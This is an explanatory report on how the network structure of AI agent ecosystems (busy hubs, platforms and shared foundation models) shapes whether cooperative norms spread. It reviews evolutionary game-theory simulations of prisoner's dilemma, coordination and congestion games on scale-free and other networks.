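# How the Network Structure of AI Agent Ecosystems Affects Which Behavioural Norms Spread

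## Agents, norms and three meanings of "hub"

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, such as finding flights, comparing them and buying a ticket. People and firms now run many such agents, and the agents increasingly encounter one another as buyers and sellers, as users of the same calendar, or as rivals for the same restaurant table. Through repeated dealings, agents can develop habits, such as honouring or breaking agreements, settling on a date format, or crowding into the same hour of the day or spreading out. The network structure of an agent ecosystem is the pattern of who deals with whom. Biologists, physicists, economists and computer scientists have all studied how far such patterns affect which habits spread. Much of the argument concerns hubs, the few points in a network where many links meet.

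### What an agent is and how agents meet

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe today's typical agent as a large language model running in a loop. The model produces a plan. Surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as a search or a payment, and returns the outcome to the model, which plans again. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that an agent's behaviour comes from the model together with its memory, tools and surroundings, so two agents built on the same model can act quite differently.

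*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It includes only systems that can make at least three tool calls on their own and change things outside the conversation. Seven of the 30 advertise form-filling, ordering or booking.

Suppose Anna's assistant and Ben's assistant both look for a table at eight on Friday through the same reservation service. If Anna's assistant takes the last table, Ben's assistant sees a different list and acts differently, even though the two exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues count this as a link, since their definition includes any channel through which one agent affects another, whether a direct message or a shared file. In mid-2026 their industry contacts rarely connected agents on purpose. Agents working for different people in an organisation interacted, if at all, through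 shared documents, calendars and code. Support for technical standards fits this pattern. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools, and only six support the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other.

### Norms, conventions and three games

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a population follow and expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to comply when they believe that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to. Brushing one's teeth is widespread but is not a norm in this sense, because nobody does it on the condition that others do. A software agent need not have beliefs in any rich sense. For it, expecting can simply mean acting based on what others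 are likely to do. Most mathematical models omit even this requirement and treat a norm as established once nearly everyone behaves alike.

A convention, such as driving on the right, is a norm that solves a matching problem, where any option works as long as everyone picks the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) describes David Lewis's 1969 analysis. Two of his conditions are that everyone prefers general conformity if almost everyone already conforms, and that another rule would have worked as well if people had followed it instead. Conventions are therefore arbitrary and self-sustaining. Norms of cooperation are harder to sustain because someone who breaks one may benefit.

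Game theory defines the difference precisely. In each table below, you choose the row and the other player chooses the column. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is theirs.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each assistant can book one table, or hold three and cancel two at the last minute. Holding three gives its user more choice whatever the other assistant does, but if both do it, both find the restaurants full. The payoffs come from the simulations in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006).

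| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns more points against both a cooperator (4 rather than 3) and a defector (2 rather than 1), so two self-interested players end with 2 each when they could have had 3 each. "Cooperative" here means making a sacrifice, because a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Bicchieri adds that once a norm of cooperation exists and players hold the right expectations, they prefer to cooperate with other cooperators, which turns the dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes, one good and one bad.

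In the matching game, two assistants must send their users to the same restaurant, and the users like both restaurants equally.

| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agents give nothing up by cooperating. Cooperating just means doing what the others do, and the only danger is that the population splits.

The congestion game reverses the payoffs. Now each user wants a quiet meal, and the assistants choose between an early and a late sitting.

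| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Late | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

With more players this becomes the minority game, in which only the less popular choice succeeds. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the examples of drivers choosing between two roads and people deciding whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, where the Irish music is enjoyable only if the place is not too crowded. Players cooperate by spreading out, or by taking turns when somebody has to lose, so a population in which everyone does the same thing has failed to cooperate.

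So a rule like "always take the early sitting" would solve a matching problem but is useless against congestion. Tossing a coin helps only partly, since two players who each toss a fair coin still collide half the time. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them. For example, when a phone call drops, the single rule "whoever rang first rings again" has one person ring and the other wait.

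Two related games are also common in this literature. In the snowdrift game (also known as hawk-dove), each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, but both would rather be the one who defects. In the stag hunt, each player does best by doing the same as the other. Both get the most from mutual cooperation, but cooperating is risky for a player who cannot count on the partner.

### The vocabulary of networks

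Researchers represent a population as a network, or graph, in which each agent is a node and each pair that interacts has a link. A node's degree is its number of links. In a star network, for example, one hub is linked to ten leaves and each leaf is linked only to the hub, so the hub has degree 10 and each leaf has degree 1.

Clustering is the share of possible links among a node's neighbours that exist. The star's ten leaves form 45 pairs, none of which is linked, so the hub's clustering is zero. *Networks in Cognitive Science* (2013) defines betweenness as the number of shortest paths between pairs of nodes that pass through a given node. The star is most unequal on this measure, because all 45 shortest paths between leaves pass through the hub and none passes through another leaf. Removing the hub would therefore leave every leaf unable to reach any other.

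Few real networks are this extreme, but many are uneven. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls off roughly as k^(−γ), with the exponent γ usually between 2 and 3. If γ is 3, nodes with 10 links are a thousand times rarer than nodes with one, and nodes with 100 links are a thousand times rarer again. This decline is still far gentler than that of a bell curve, under which a node with a hundred times the typical degree would practically never occur. Szabó and Fáth cite the World Wide Web as a scale-free network and some friendship networks as the opposite kind, in which most people have a similar number of links. According to *Hierarchical Organization in Complex Networks*, a hub's neighbours in many real networks seldom link to one another, and the hub serves as a bridge between small, tight groups. The part of a real network close to a big hub therefore looks a little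 like the star.

Agents may deal with each other over one network and learn over another, which matters a good deal for software. Ben's assistant may compete with hundreds of others for tables without finding out how any of them tried to get one. Most models, including the main ones in Szabó and Fáth's review, use one network for both.

### Play, earn, copy

Researchers use evolutionary game theory to simulate which behaviour spreads through such a network. The theory began in biology, where a successful strategy spreads because its carriers have more offspring. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) also describes cultural evolution, in which individuals copy behaviour that has worked well for others. A typical simulation repeats three steps: each agent plays the game with its neighbours, adds up its payoffs, then compares its total with a neighbour's and may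 copy that neighbour's behaviour.

As a baseline, suppose a large population has no network structure, so everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and a share x of them cooperates. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, a cooperator earns 1 + 2x per meeting on average and a defector earns 2 + 2x. The defector earns 1 point more whatever x is, so copying tends to wipe out cooperation.

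A network can change this, because agents no longer all meet the same mix of partners. *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation* traces the idea to Nowak and May, who in 1992 put players on a square grid with four neighbours each and had every player imitate its most successful neighbour. Cooperation survived in clusters. With the same payoffs, a player deep inside a block of cooperators earns 4 × 3 = 12, while a defector just outside a straight edge of the block touches one cooperator and three defectors and earns 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. A cooperator on the edge neighbours both, so it imitates the higher-earning cooperator behind it and keeps cooperating. Later work replaced the grid with less regular networks. Hubs owe much of their good reputation to simulations in which scale-free networks raised cooperation. Among the later studies, *Evolution of Cooperation in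 Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) compared prisoner's dilemma, hawk-dove and coordination games across networks that differed in average degree, degree inequality and clustering.

Always copying the best neighbour is a crude assumption, since real learners make mistakes. A common replacement is the Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from statistical physics. Agent A looks at agent B and adopts B's behaviour with probability

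p = 1/(1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B)))

where f_A and f_B are the two agents' payoffs and β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs count. Suppose A cooperated and earned 1 while B defected and earned 4. With β = 1 the exponent is −3 and p = 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 0.95. A will very probably switch, though about one time in twenty it will not. If β is 0, payoffs make no difference and p is always one half; as β grows without limit, A copies B whenever B has earned more and never when B has earned less. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) still lists the rule among the commonly used ways to model an evolving population.

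Copying cannot introduce a behaviour that nobody in the population already shows. In a finite population, it eventually leaves everyone doing the same thing, and nothing changes after that unless an agent experiments. Szabó and Fáth compare copying with "best response" rules, under which an agent chooses the best reply to its neighbours' current behaviour and so may do something none of them does. Whether copying or best response better describes an agent built on a language model is an empirical question.

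### Three things that go by the name of "hub"

In discussions of AI agents, "hub" can mean a busy agent, a platform or a shared model. Results about graphs apply to some of these much more than to others.

The most straightforward kind of hub is a busy agent with high degree, such as a retailer's purchasing agent that bargains with hundreds of suppliers' agents. It plays the game and earns payoffs, and other agents may copy it. If agents do learn by copying, the graph results apply to it without changes.

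A platform carries the interactions between other agents, as the reservation service does for Anna's and Ben's assistants. Whether it is a hub depends on how one draws the network. If the service is in the middle with ten assistants around it, the network is the star. If the service is instead part of the background, the shared medium that Reid and colleagues call the substrate, then any assistant can affect any other. The network then has 45 links, every assistant has degree 9, and there is no hub. The second drawing seems fairer if the service only passes bookings along. If it ranks restaurants, charges for late cancellations or bans assistants that hold spare tables, it plainly shapes behaviour, but it does so by setting terms rather than by playing the game, and no assistant copies it for earning more.

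The shared model is the hardest to fit into a graph. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, three families of foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which developers build their products). Two assistants on the same model share a decision rule, a common way of turning situations into actions. Drawing the model as the centre of a star would be misleading, though, because the assistants may never affect each other. If a dishonest seller teaches one of them to distrust a certain kind of offer, and the lesson stays in that assistant's own memory, nothing passes to the other. If the developer updates the model, both can change on the same day without any link between them or any copying.

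Theorems and simulations about hubs therefore do not automatically apply to foundation models. They assume that each node has its own behaviour and payoff, and can revise its behaviour in light of that payoff. A foundation model has no payoff in the games its agents play. Firms may do something like copying when they switch to the model their successful rivals use, and nine of the 30 indexed agents let users choose among providers. But then the nodes are firms, and a whole bundle of behaviours spreads at once.

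A shared rule also changes what can happen within a single game. If two agents always decide alike, only the diagonal cells of each table remain. In the prisoner's dilemma they get 3 each or 2 each, and neither can get 4. They always match in the matching game and always lose the congestion game. Agents on one model fall short of this extreme because their instructions, memories and tools differ. Researchers who worry about "monoculture", meaning many agents deciding alike because their models are the same or similar, have to establish how close to it they come. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw in a design can still appear in all its running copies, including those that have never had contact.

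## The view that hubs protect cooperation

The view that hubs protect cooperation rests mainly on computer simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. In this section, a hub is an agent with many connections, not a platform or a shared model. If agents copy whoever earns more, a hub that cheats soon has neighbours who also cheat and nobody left to exploit, while a hub that cooperates gains cooperative neighbours and earns more. Such copying should therefore let a network with a few hubs sustain cooperation under conditions that would destroy it in other networks.

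### Cooperation on unequal networks

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco made the argument prominent with *Scale-Free Networks Provide a Unifying Framework for the Emergence of Cooperation* (2005). They used a simplified prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn R = 1 each and two defectors earn P = 0 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S = 0 and the defector earns T, the temptation to defect, which is greater than 1.

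Szabó and Fáth report that on a square grid, cooperators in this game die out under the Fermi rule once T exceeds about 1.1, even with the amount of random copying error that suits them best. On scale-free networks with an average of four links per agent, Santos and Pacheco found high levels of cooperation across the whole range of temptations they tried. Cooperation on scale-free networks also rose with the average number of links, whereas on a ring where everyone had equally many neighbours, extra links narrowed the range of temptations cooperators could withstand. Cooperators on the ring could survive with anything from 4 to about 64 neighbours each.

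Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, extended the work to the snowdrift game and the stag hunt by varying T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. They placed 10,000 agents on four networks. The first linked every agent to every other, and the second was random, with most agents having a similar number of links. The third was a Barabási–Albert network, which grows by adding agents that prefer to link to those with many links already, so the oldest agents become hubs and tend to be linked to one another. They made the fourth by repeatedly swapping the ends of randomly chosen links in Barabási–Albert networks, which kept each agent's number of links but randomised where they led.

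Half the agents, chosen at random, started as cooperators. After each round of games, every agent x compared its total earnings with those of one randomly chosen neighbour y. If y had earned more, x adopted y's behaviour with probability

p = (f_y − f_x) / (k_max × D)

where f_x and f_y are the two totals, k_max is the number of links of whichever agent has more, and D is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game (1.5 if T = 1.5 and S = 0). The denominator keeps p from exceeding 1. Unlike the Fermi rule, this one never has an agent copy a poorer neighbour. Santos and colleagues let the population run for 10,000 rounds and averaged over the next 1,000, with 100 runs for each setting.

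In the fully linked population, cooperators vanished from the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation increased in all three games as links were distributed more unequally among agents. It was highest on the Barabási–Albert networks, where defectors disappeared across the entire range of the snowdrift game. The results were the same for populations of up to 100,000 and whether agents revised their behaviour all at once or in turn.

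The prisoner's dilemma results were more modest, because there S is below 0 and a cooperator loses whenever it meets a defector. Santos and colleagues found that this loss threatens cooperation more than the temptation T does. A cooperator with N neighbours, N_D of them defectors, earns N + (S − 1)N_D. With 20 neighbours and 8 defectors, that comes to 12 if S = 0 but only 4 if S = −1. Subtracting 2 from each payoff in the previous section's table-booking game, so that mutual defection gives 0, leaves T = 2 and S = −1, the values least favourable to cooperation in the range that Santos and colleagues studied. A cooperating hub in that game earns nothing if half its neighbours defect. Simulations that set S = 0, as most of those below do, therefore give cooperating hubs higher payoffs than they would get in the table-booking game.

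The advantage may also fade over time. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) studied a group version of the dilemma, in which each agent and its neighbours can pay into a shared pot that is multiplied by a factor r and split equally among everyone in the group. Earlier work on this game had found more cooperation on scale-free networks than on a ring. When Manfredi and colleagues allowed runs of up to ten million rounds, the difference tended to disappear.

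### Two hubs, step by step

Suppose T = 1.5 and S = 0, and a hub has 20 neighbours, of which 12 cooperate and 8 defect. Each neighbour is a leaf whose only link is to the hub.

If the hub cooperates, it earns 12. A defecting leaf earns 1.5, all of it from the hub. Although the leaf is cheating the hub, the hub will not copy it, because the leaf earns much less. The leaf copies the hub with probability (12 − 1.5)/(20 × 1.5) = 0.35, so about three of the eight defectors will switch in the first round. Each switch adds 1 to the hub's earnings and makes the remaining defectors more likely to switch.

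If the hub defects, it earns 12 × 1.5 = 18, so in the first round defection pays better. But its cooperating leaves earn 0, and each copies the hub with probability 18/30 = 0.6. About seven of the twelve become defectors at once, and the hub loses 1.5 for each of them. Feeding the average result of each round into the next gives roughly these incomes:

| | Cooperating hub | Defecting hub |
|---|---|---|
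| Start | 12 | 18 |
| After 1 round | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| After 2 rounds | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| After 3 rounds | 18.6 | 4.5 |

The cooperating hub's income climbs towards 20 and the defecting hub's sinks towards 0. The defector's lead lasts for a single round.

If the two hubs are neighbours, the cooperating hub is at risk of copying the defecting one only at the start, while the defecting hub is richer. (Their link adds at most 1.5 to either income, so it can be left out of the table.) The chance that it switches in the first round is only about 1 in 100, because it looks at one of its 21 neighbours per round and would copy a hub earning 18 about one time in five. Once the cooperating hub is much richer, the defecting hub copies it about 60% of the times it looks at it, so the defecting hub takes thirty-odd rounds on average to convert. This is much longer than its income takes to collapse, but still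 a small part of a 10,000-round simulation.

Szabó and Fáth illustrate the same process with a simulation of two linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting, with 49 other neighbours each and T = 1.5. To represent the rest of the network, they let the neighbours pick up behaviour from one another at random with probability 0.1. On average over 1,000 runs, cooperation spread around the cooperating hub and shrank around the defecting one until the cooperating hub had the highest payoff of any agent in the simulation. This worked only if both hubs had many neighbours, though not exactly the same number, and the random influence from outside was not too strong.

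### Why hubs need links to one another

A defecting hub with no link to another hub would never return to cooperation. It would convert all its leaves to defection, and its income would then fall to 0. Under this rule, an agent starts cooperating only if it sees a cooperator earning more than it does, and all the hub's neighbours would be defectors earning 0.

One cooperating hub as a neighbour may not be enough. When the defecting hub in the example switches to cooperation, nearly all its leaves are still defectors. It earns 1 from the other hub and little or nothing from the leaves, while each defecting leaf now earns 1.5 by exploiting it. The leaves have no reason to copy the hub, and the hub may copy one of them and go back to defecting. If the hub had two cooperating hubs as neighbours, it would earn 2, more than a leaf's 1.5, and the leaves could start to copy it. A few cooperators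 arriving from elsewhere in the network would help in the same way, and the random copying in Szabó and Fáth's simulation produces such cooperators.

Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) reached a related result for whole networks in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*. Groups that cannot sustain cooperation separately, including star networks, may sustain it once they are joined, and stars joined in a ring do so especially well.

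Researchers have also tested the importance of links between hubs by removing them. According to Szabó and Fáth, cooperation then "evaporates". Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, describe the same early finding more cautiously, as a notable fall that still left more cooperation than on regular networks. The milder description fits the results of Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, who found that randomising the links reduced cooperation but still left it above the level of more equal networks. The presence of hubs seems to account for part of the benefit, and the links between them for much of the rest.

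### The cooperative core

Two very different populations can have the same average level of cooperation. If 60% of agents cooperate at any moment, they may be the same 60% throughout, or everyone may be switching back and forth. Only the first case looks much like a norm among the cooperators, because partners can rely little on an agent that keeps switching.

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues ran the game with S = 0 on networks of 4,000 agents. Once cooperation levelled off, they tracked every agent for another 10,000 rounds. Some agents always cooperated, some always defected and the rest switched between the two. On Barabási–Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed one connected core, which contained the hubs. On random networks, where agents had fairly equal numbers of links, the permanent cooperators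 usually split into several separate groups.

A core lasts because its members earn a lot from each other. A member with k_c cooperating neighbours earns k_c, and a defector next to it earns more only if it exploits more than k_c/T cooperators. For a member with 12 cooperating neighbours and T = 1.5, that threshold is 8. A hub is therefore safe unless a defector next to it exploits many cooperators, and most agents in a scale-free network have fewer than eight neighbours. A single core is also less exposed than many small ones, because fewer of its members are connected to agents that sometimes defect.

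As the temptation to defect (T) rose, the core of permanent cooperators on the Barabási–Albert networks shrank gradually from the outside, losing the hubs last, whereas permanent cooperation on the more equal networks collapsed abruptly. But at low temptations the more equal networks had the larger share of permanent cooperators, so hubs helped only when temptation was at least moderately strong.

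The survival of cooperation can also depend on how many cooperators there are at the start. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues varied this initial share. On the more equal networks, when temptation was high, cooperation survived only if the share exceeded a threshold. On Barabási–Albert networks, some cooperation survived on average however small the initial share, provided that temptation was in the range where cooperation and defection can coexist. This may be because a small minority placed at random will sometimes include a hub.

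The core depends on how the hubs are connected. Poncela and colleagues rewired Barabási–Albert networks into random scale-free graphs, in which hubs were linked to each other no more often than by chance. Cooperation survived higher temptations than on the more equal networks, but not as high as before the rewiring. The core sometimes broke into pieces, and there were even fewer permanent cooperators than on the more equal networks. When the temptation T was between about 1.2 and 1.9, most agents were fluctuating, so there was a fair amount of cooperation but little that a partner could have relied on.

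Clustering, or links among a hub's neighbours, makes the leaves somewhat less dependent on the hub. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, compared networks of 5,000 agents that had the same distribution of links but different clustering, from almost 0 to 0.65. At 0.65, nearly all agents cooperated up to T = 2, whereas with almost no clustering, cooperation declined steadily as T rose.

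In the example with 20 neighbours, suppose the hub defects and only two cooperating leaves remain, so the hub earns 3. If the leaves are not linked to each other, each earns 0 and copies the hub with probability 3/30. If they are linked, each earns 1 from the other and the probability drops to 2/30. Linked leaves may still defect eventually, but they keep cooperating for longer, and in the meantime the hub may return to cooperation.

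The drawback of clustering is that cooperation fails suddenly. In the most clustered networks that Assenza and colleagues studied, cooperation fell from nearly complete to nothing as T rose from 2 to 2.5. Defection spread through agents of every degree at once, whereas without clustering it took over the less connected agents first and gradually reached the hubs.

Clusters can sustain cooperation in place of hubs. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2017) examined artificial networks, a map of the Internet and a network of scientific collaborations. Under some conditions, tight groups of cooperators sustained cooperation better than the most connected nodes did, and a more unequal distribution of links could hinder cooperation. Many real networks are both unequal and clustered, so cooperation attributed to hubs may sometimes be due to the groups around them.

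### What would follow for agents

The purchasing agents of a few large retailers might each deal with hundreds of suppliers' agents and also sell surplus stock to one another. Cooperating here means delivering what was promised. If the simulations applied, this arrangement would favour honest dealing more than one in which every agent had the same small number of partners. A purchasing agent that cheated would earn more at first, but its suppliers would learn to cheat it in return, and it would end up poorer than an honest competitor.

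It would then make sense to establish honest dealing first among the busiest agents and to make sure that they deal with each other. Poncela and colleagues analysed this approach mathematically on random scale-free graphs, where every agent above a certain number of links initially cooperated and every agent below it defected. Cooperation persisted when the temptation to defect, T, was above 1, at a level that depended on T and the cutoff. *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) reports that on networks with unequally distributed links, a prisoner's dilemma between pairs of agents becomes something like a coordination game for the whole population, which is drawn towards a common behaviour. On more equal networks, cooperators and defectors tend to coexist. Establishing cooperation among the hubs early could therefore have a large and lasting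 effect.

All of this depends on four assumptions about how agents earn, learn and meet. The first is that an agent's payoffs are added up across its links. The hub in the example earns 12 to the leaf's 1.5 because its payoff is the sum of 20 games, and its advantage largely disappears if agents compare earnings per link. The second is that maintaining 20 links doesn't reduce the hub's payoff. A purchasing agent's owner may well care about total profit, as the first assumption requires, but dealing with each supplier costs something.

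The models also assume that agents copy richer neighbours, but a supplier's agent may be unable to see what its neighbours earn. Even when agents can see this, the results depend on the exact copying rule. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) found that the benefit of unequal networks was robust mainly in snowdrift games. When agents always imitated their most successful neighbour, more unequal networks reduced cooperation in the stag hunt, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was highest when networks were moderately unequal. These results qualify the conclusion of Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts that unequal networks help in every dilemma, which they reached using a more gradual copying rule.

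Conformity weakens the hubs further. Manfredi and colleagues had agents weigh a neighbour's earnings against how common its behaviour was around them, so a rich hub with mostly defecting neighbours could copy the majority. Without conformity, every agent in the scale-free networks ended up cooperating when the shared pot grew by a factor of 4 or more. When most agents cared mainly about conforming, about half the runs ended in full cooperation and half in full defection, and making cooperation more profitable hardly changed that split. Hubs may protect cooperation better if they learn differently from everyone else. In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026), cooperation rose when hubs drew on more social information but also gave more weight to their own. The study checked this result against collaboration networks on the software platform GitHub.

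The fourth assumption is that the network is fixed. In the example, the leaves of a defecting hub cannot link to anyone else, so they become defectors. Real suppliers might leave. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, let agents change partners and found that this could rescue cooperation. They also found that where agents have many links on average, an unequal network cannot sustain cooperation unless agents can change those links. This limits the earlier result that extra links help.

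Hubs can also form when agents are free to change partners. Szabó and Fáth describe simulations in which agents who had just copied a defector could drop their link to it and connect to a random agent instead. Highly connected leaders emerged, most of them cooperators, and cooperation reached levels as high as in Santos and Pacheco's fixed networks. But a sudden change in a leader's behaviour could cascade through much of the network.

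## The view that the hub advantage depends on payoffs and wiring

The simulations in which hubs (well-connected agents) protect cooperation mostly add up an agent's payoffs across its links, deduct nothing for each link and connect the hubs to one another. Critics have changed each of these features and found that the hubs' advantage can shrink, vanish or become a handicap.

### Earnings per link

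The cooperating hub in the earlier example has 20 leaves, of which 12 cooperate and 8 defect, with T = 1.5 and S = 0. It earned 12 when it added up its payoffs. If agents compare earnings per link, the hub earns 12/20 = 0.6, while a defecting leaf still earns 1.5 because it has only one link. The leaf now has no reason to copy the hub, and the hub may copy the leaf. Averaged payoffs stay within the game's payoff range, so the copying rule no longer needs to divide by the number of links. The hub looks at a defecting leaf with probability 8/20 = 0.4 and then copies it with probability (1.5 − 0.6)/1.5 = 0.6, so it switches in the first round with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

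More cooperating leaves would not solve the problem. A cooperator can earn at most 1 per link, while a leaf that defects against a cooperating hub always earns T, which is more than 1. The hub can never convert a defecting leaf, so it is safe only if no leaf defects. A defecting hub earns 18/20 = 0.9 per link while its cooperating leaves earn 0, so each of them still copies it with probability 0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

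Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, attribute this asymmetry to averaging, which makes agents in different positions play different games. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. When a hub with 20 leaves cooperates with one of them, the leaf gains the full b, but the hub's average payoff falls by only c/20. When a leaf cooperates, it loses the full c and raises the hub's average by only b/20. For the leaves, which make up nearly the whole population, the loss from cooperating is therefore 20 times as large, relative to the benefit it gives, as it would be with accumulated payoffs. In the paper's simulations, scale-free networks supported much less cooperation with averaged payoffs than with accumulated ones, and for some games less than a square grid did.

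*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) reports that when payoffs are averaged, cooperators can still reach the hubs but struggle to stay there because defectors keep displacing them. The agents with the fewest links end up leading the rest. The study also moved gradually between averaged and accumulated payoffs, and even a slight weight on accumulated payoffs made behaviour flow outwards from the hubs again.

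The size of the gap also depends on how many links agents have. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) started with only a few cooperators and found that extra links reduced cooperation when agents added up their payoffs but increased it when they averaged them. Adding and averaging therefore gave more similar results in densely connected networks.

### When links cost something

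Even an agent that cares about its total earnings can lose by having many links. If every link costs 1 per round, the cooperating hub, with 20 links, earns 12 − 20 = −8, while the defecting leaf, with one link, earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

| How agents count payoffs | Cooperating hub | Defecting leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Added up, free links | 12 | 1.5 |
| Averaged per link | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Added up, each link costs 1 | −8 | 0.5 |

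The hub's payoff, 12 − 20h, exceeds the leaf's, 1.5 − h, only if the link cost h is below 10.5/19, or about 0.55. In a whole network, a hub may have fewer cooperating neighbours and so can lose this advantage at a lower link cost.

Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, looked for that point in simulations of 5,000 agents with an average of eight links each. Some populations had Barabási–Albert networks, and in the others every agent had exactly eight randomly chosen neighbours. Half the agents started as cooperators, and they copied richer neighbours by the same rule as in the work of Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts. Link costs made no difference on the equal networks, because everyone paid the same amount. On the scale-free networks they made a great deal of difference:

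- Below a cost of about 0.24, busy agents earned more than others, and the scale-free networks kept their advantage.
- Between about 0.24 and 2, busy agents earned less than others and changed their behaviour more often, following their less connected neighbours. At a cost of 0.3, scale-free networks had more cooperators than equal ones only up to T = 1.4, and at 0.6 only up to T = 1.1. At a cost of 1 the advantage had gone completely.
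- Above about 2, the least connected agents did best simply because they played least, and they hardly ever changed. About half the population was still cooperating after 5,000 rounds, but only because half had started that way. Some agents kept their initial behaviour for more than 300,000 rounds.

The high cooperation at the highest costs is therefore not evidence that hubs help, and Masuda expected it to fall eventually. Agents that could drop their links would presumably do so long before then, but the links in these networks were fixed.

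Charging for each link subtracts a constant from every payoff in the game. If all agents have the same number of links, this doesn't change how their scores compare, but on an unequal network it can reverse who copies whom. The original table-booking game pays at least 1 per meeting, so an assistant with many links almost always outscores one with few. A cooperating hub with 20 links, half of them to defectors, earns 10 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 40, and a defecting leaf beside it earns 4. Once 2 is subtracted from every payoff, as in the previous section, the hub earns 0 and the leaf earns 2. In both versions, defecting earns an agent 1 point more per meeting than cooperating. Whether a hub can protect cooperation thus depends partly on how a bad meeting compares with no meeting at all, which the definition of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't specify.

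### Which payoffs fit AI agents

A platform that takes a fee on every transaction earns more as its traffic grows, which fits the assumption that payoffs accumulate. But no assistant copies a platform such as a reservation service, so the platform's income cannot protect cooperation in the way the simulations describe. The assumption fits better if the platform also runs its own agent, such as one that buys stock from the sellers it hosts.

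An agent that pays for computing every time it negotiates resembles the agents in Masuda's model. Mutual cooperation there earns each agent 1, so at the boundary of 0.24 a link costs about a quarter of what each side earns from an honest deal. An agent that spends a few cents on model calls to arrange a large shipment would be far below the boundary. An agent that haggles over cheap items and pays for many conversations that end without a sale could well be above it. The boundary would change with the network and the game, so 0.24 is at best a guide to the order of magnitude.

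Even when links take few resources to maintain, the hub advantage depends on whether people copy or keep a behaviour because of its total payoff or its average payoff. A firm's revenue is a total, but a developer who keeps whichever version of an agent closes the largest share of its deals is using an average. A shop owner who adopts the software of the biggest seller in town is responding to a total. Both habits are plausible, and they have opposite implications for the hub advantage.

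Some kinds of cooperation also cost the same however many agents benefit. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) distinguishes cases in which costs and benefits grow with the number of recipients from cases in which they are fixed. A purchasing agent that honours its agreements bears the cost of each one, but publishing a warning about a fraudulent seller costs it about the same whether the warning has ten readers or a thousand. Hubs should be able to give this second kind of help at little cost, so models that use averaged payoffs and per-link costs may understate how much hubs would contribute.

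The hub advantage also depends on how often agents interact before revising their behaviour. Most models let every agent play all its neighbours once before anyone revises. Maciejewski and colleagues instead let meetings and revisions happen at random times. When agents met rarely between revisions, unequal networks supported more cooperation than equal ones. When they met often, the two kinds of network supported almost the same level of cooperation, because chance differences in how often agents played grew on the equal networks as well. AI agents that complete thousands of deals between updates may be closer to the second case.

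### The same hubs, wired differently

Summing payoffs and making links free does not guarantee cooperation. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, rewired Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 agents without changing any agent's number of links. They scored each network by how strongly its well-connected agents were linked to one another, with 1 as the maximum. When the temptation to defect was high, cooperation did well only in networks scoring between about 0.35 and 0.45. In networks with much higher scores, most hubs defected.

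Nath and colleagues found that too many links between hubs harmed cooperation, which complicates the earlier finding that breaking up such links reduces it. One possible reason is that hubs connected mainly to each other begin to resemble a fully linked population, where defectors do well. Whatever the reason, networks whose hubs have the same numbers of links can have very different levels of cooperation.

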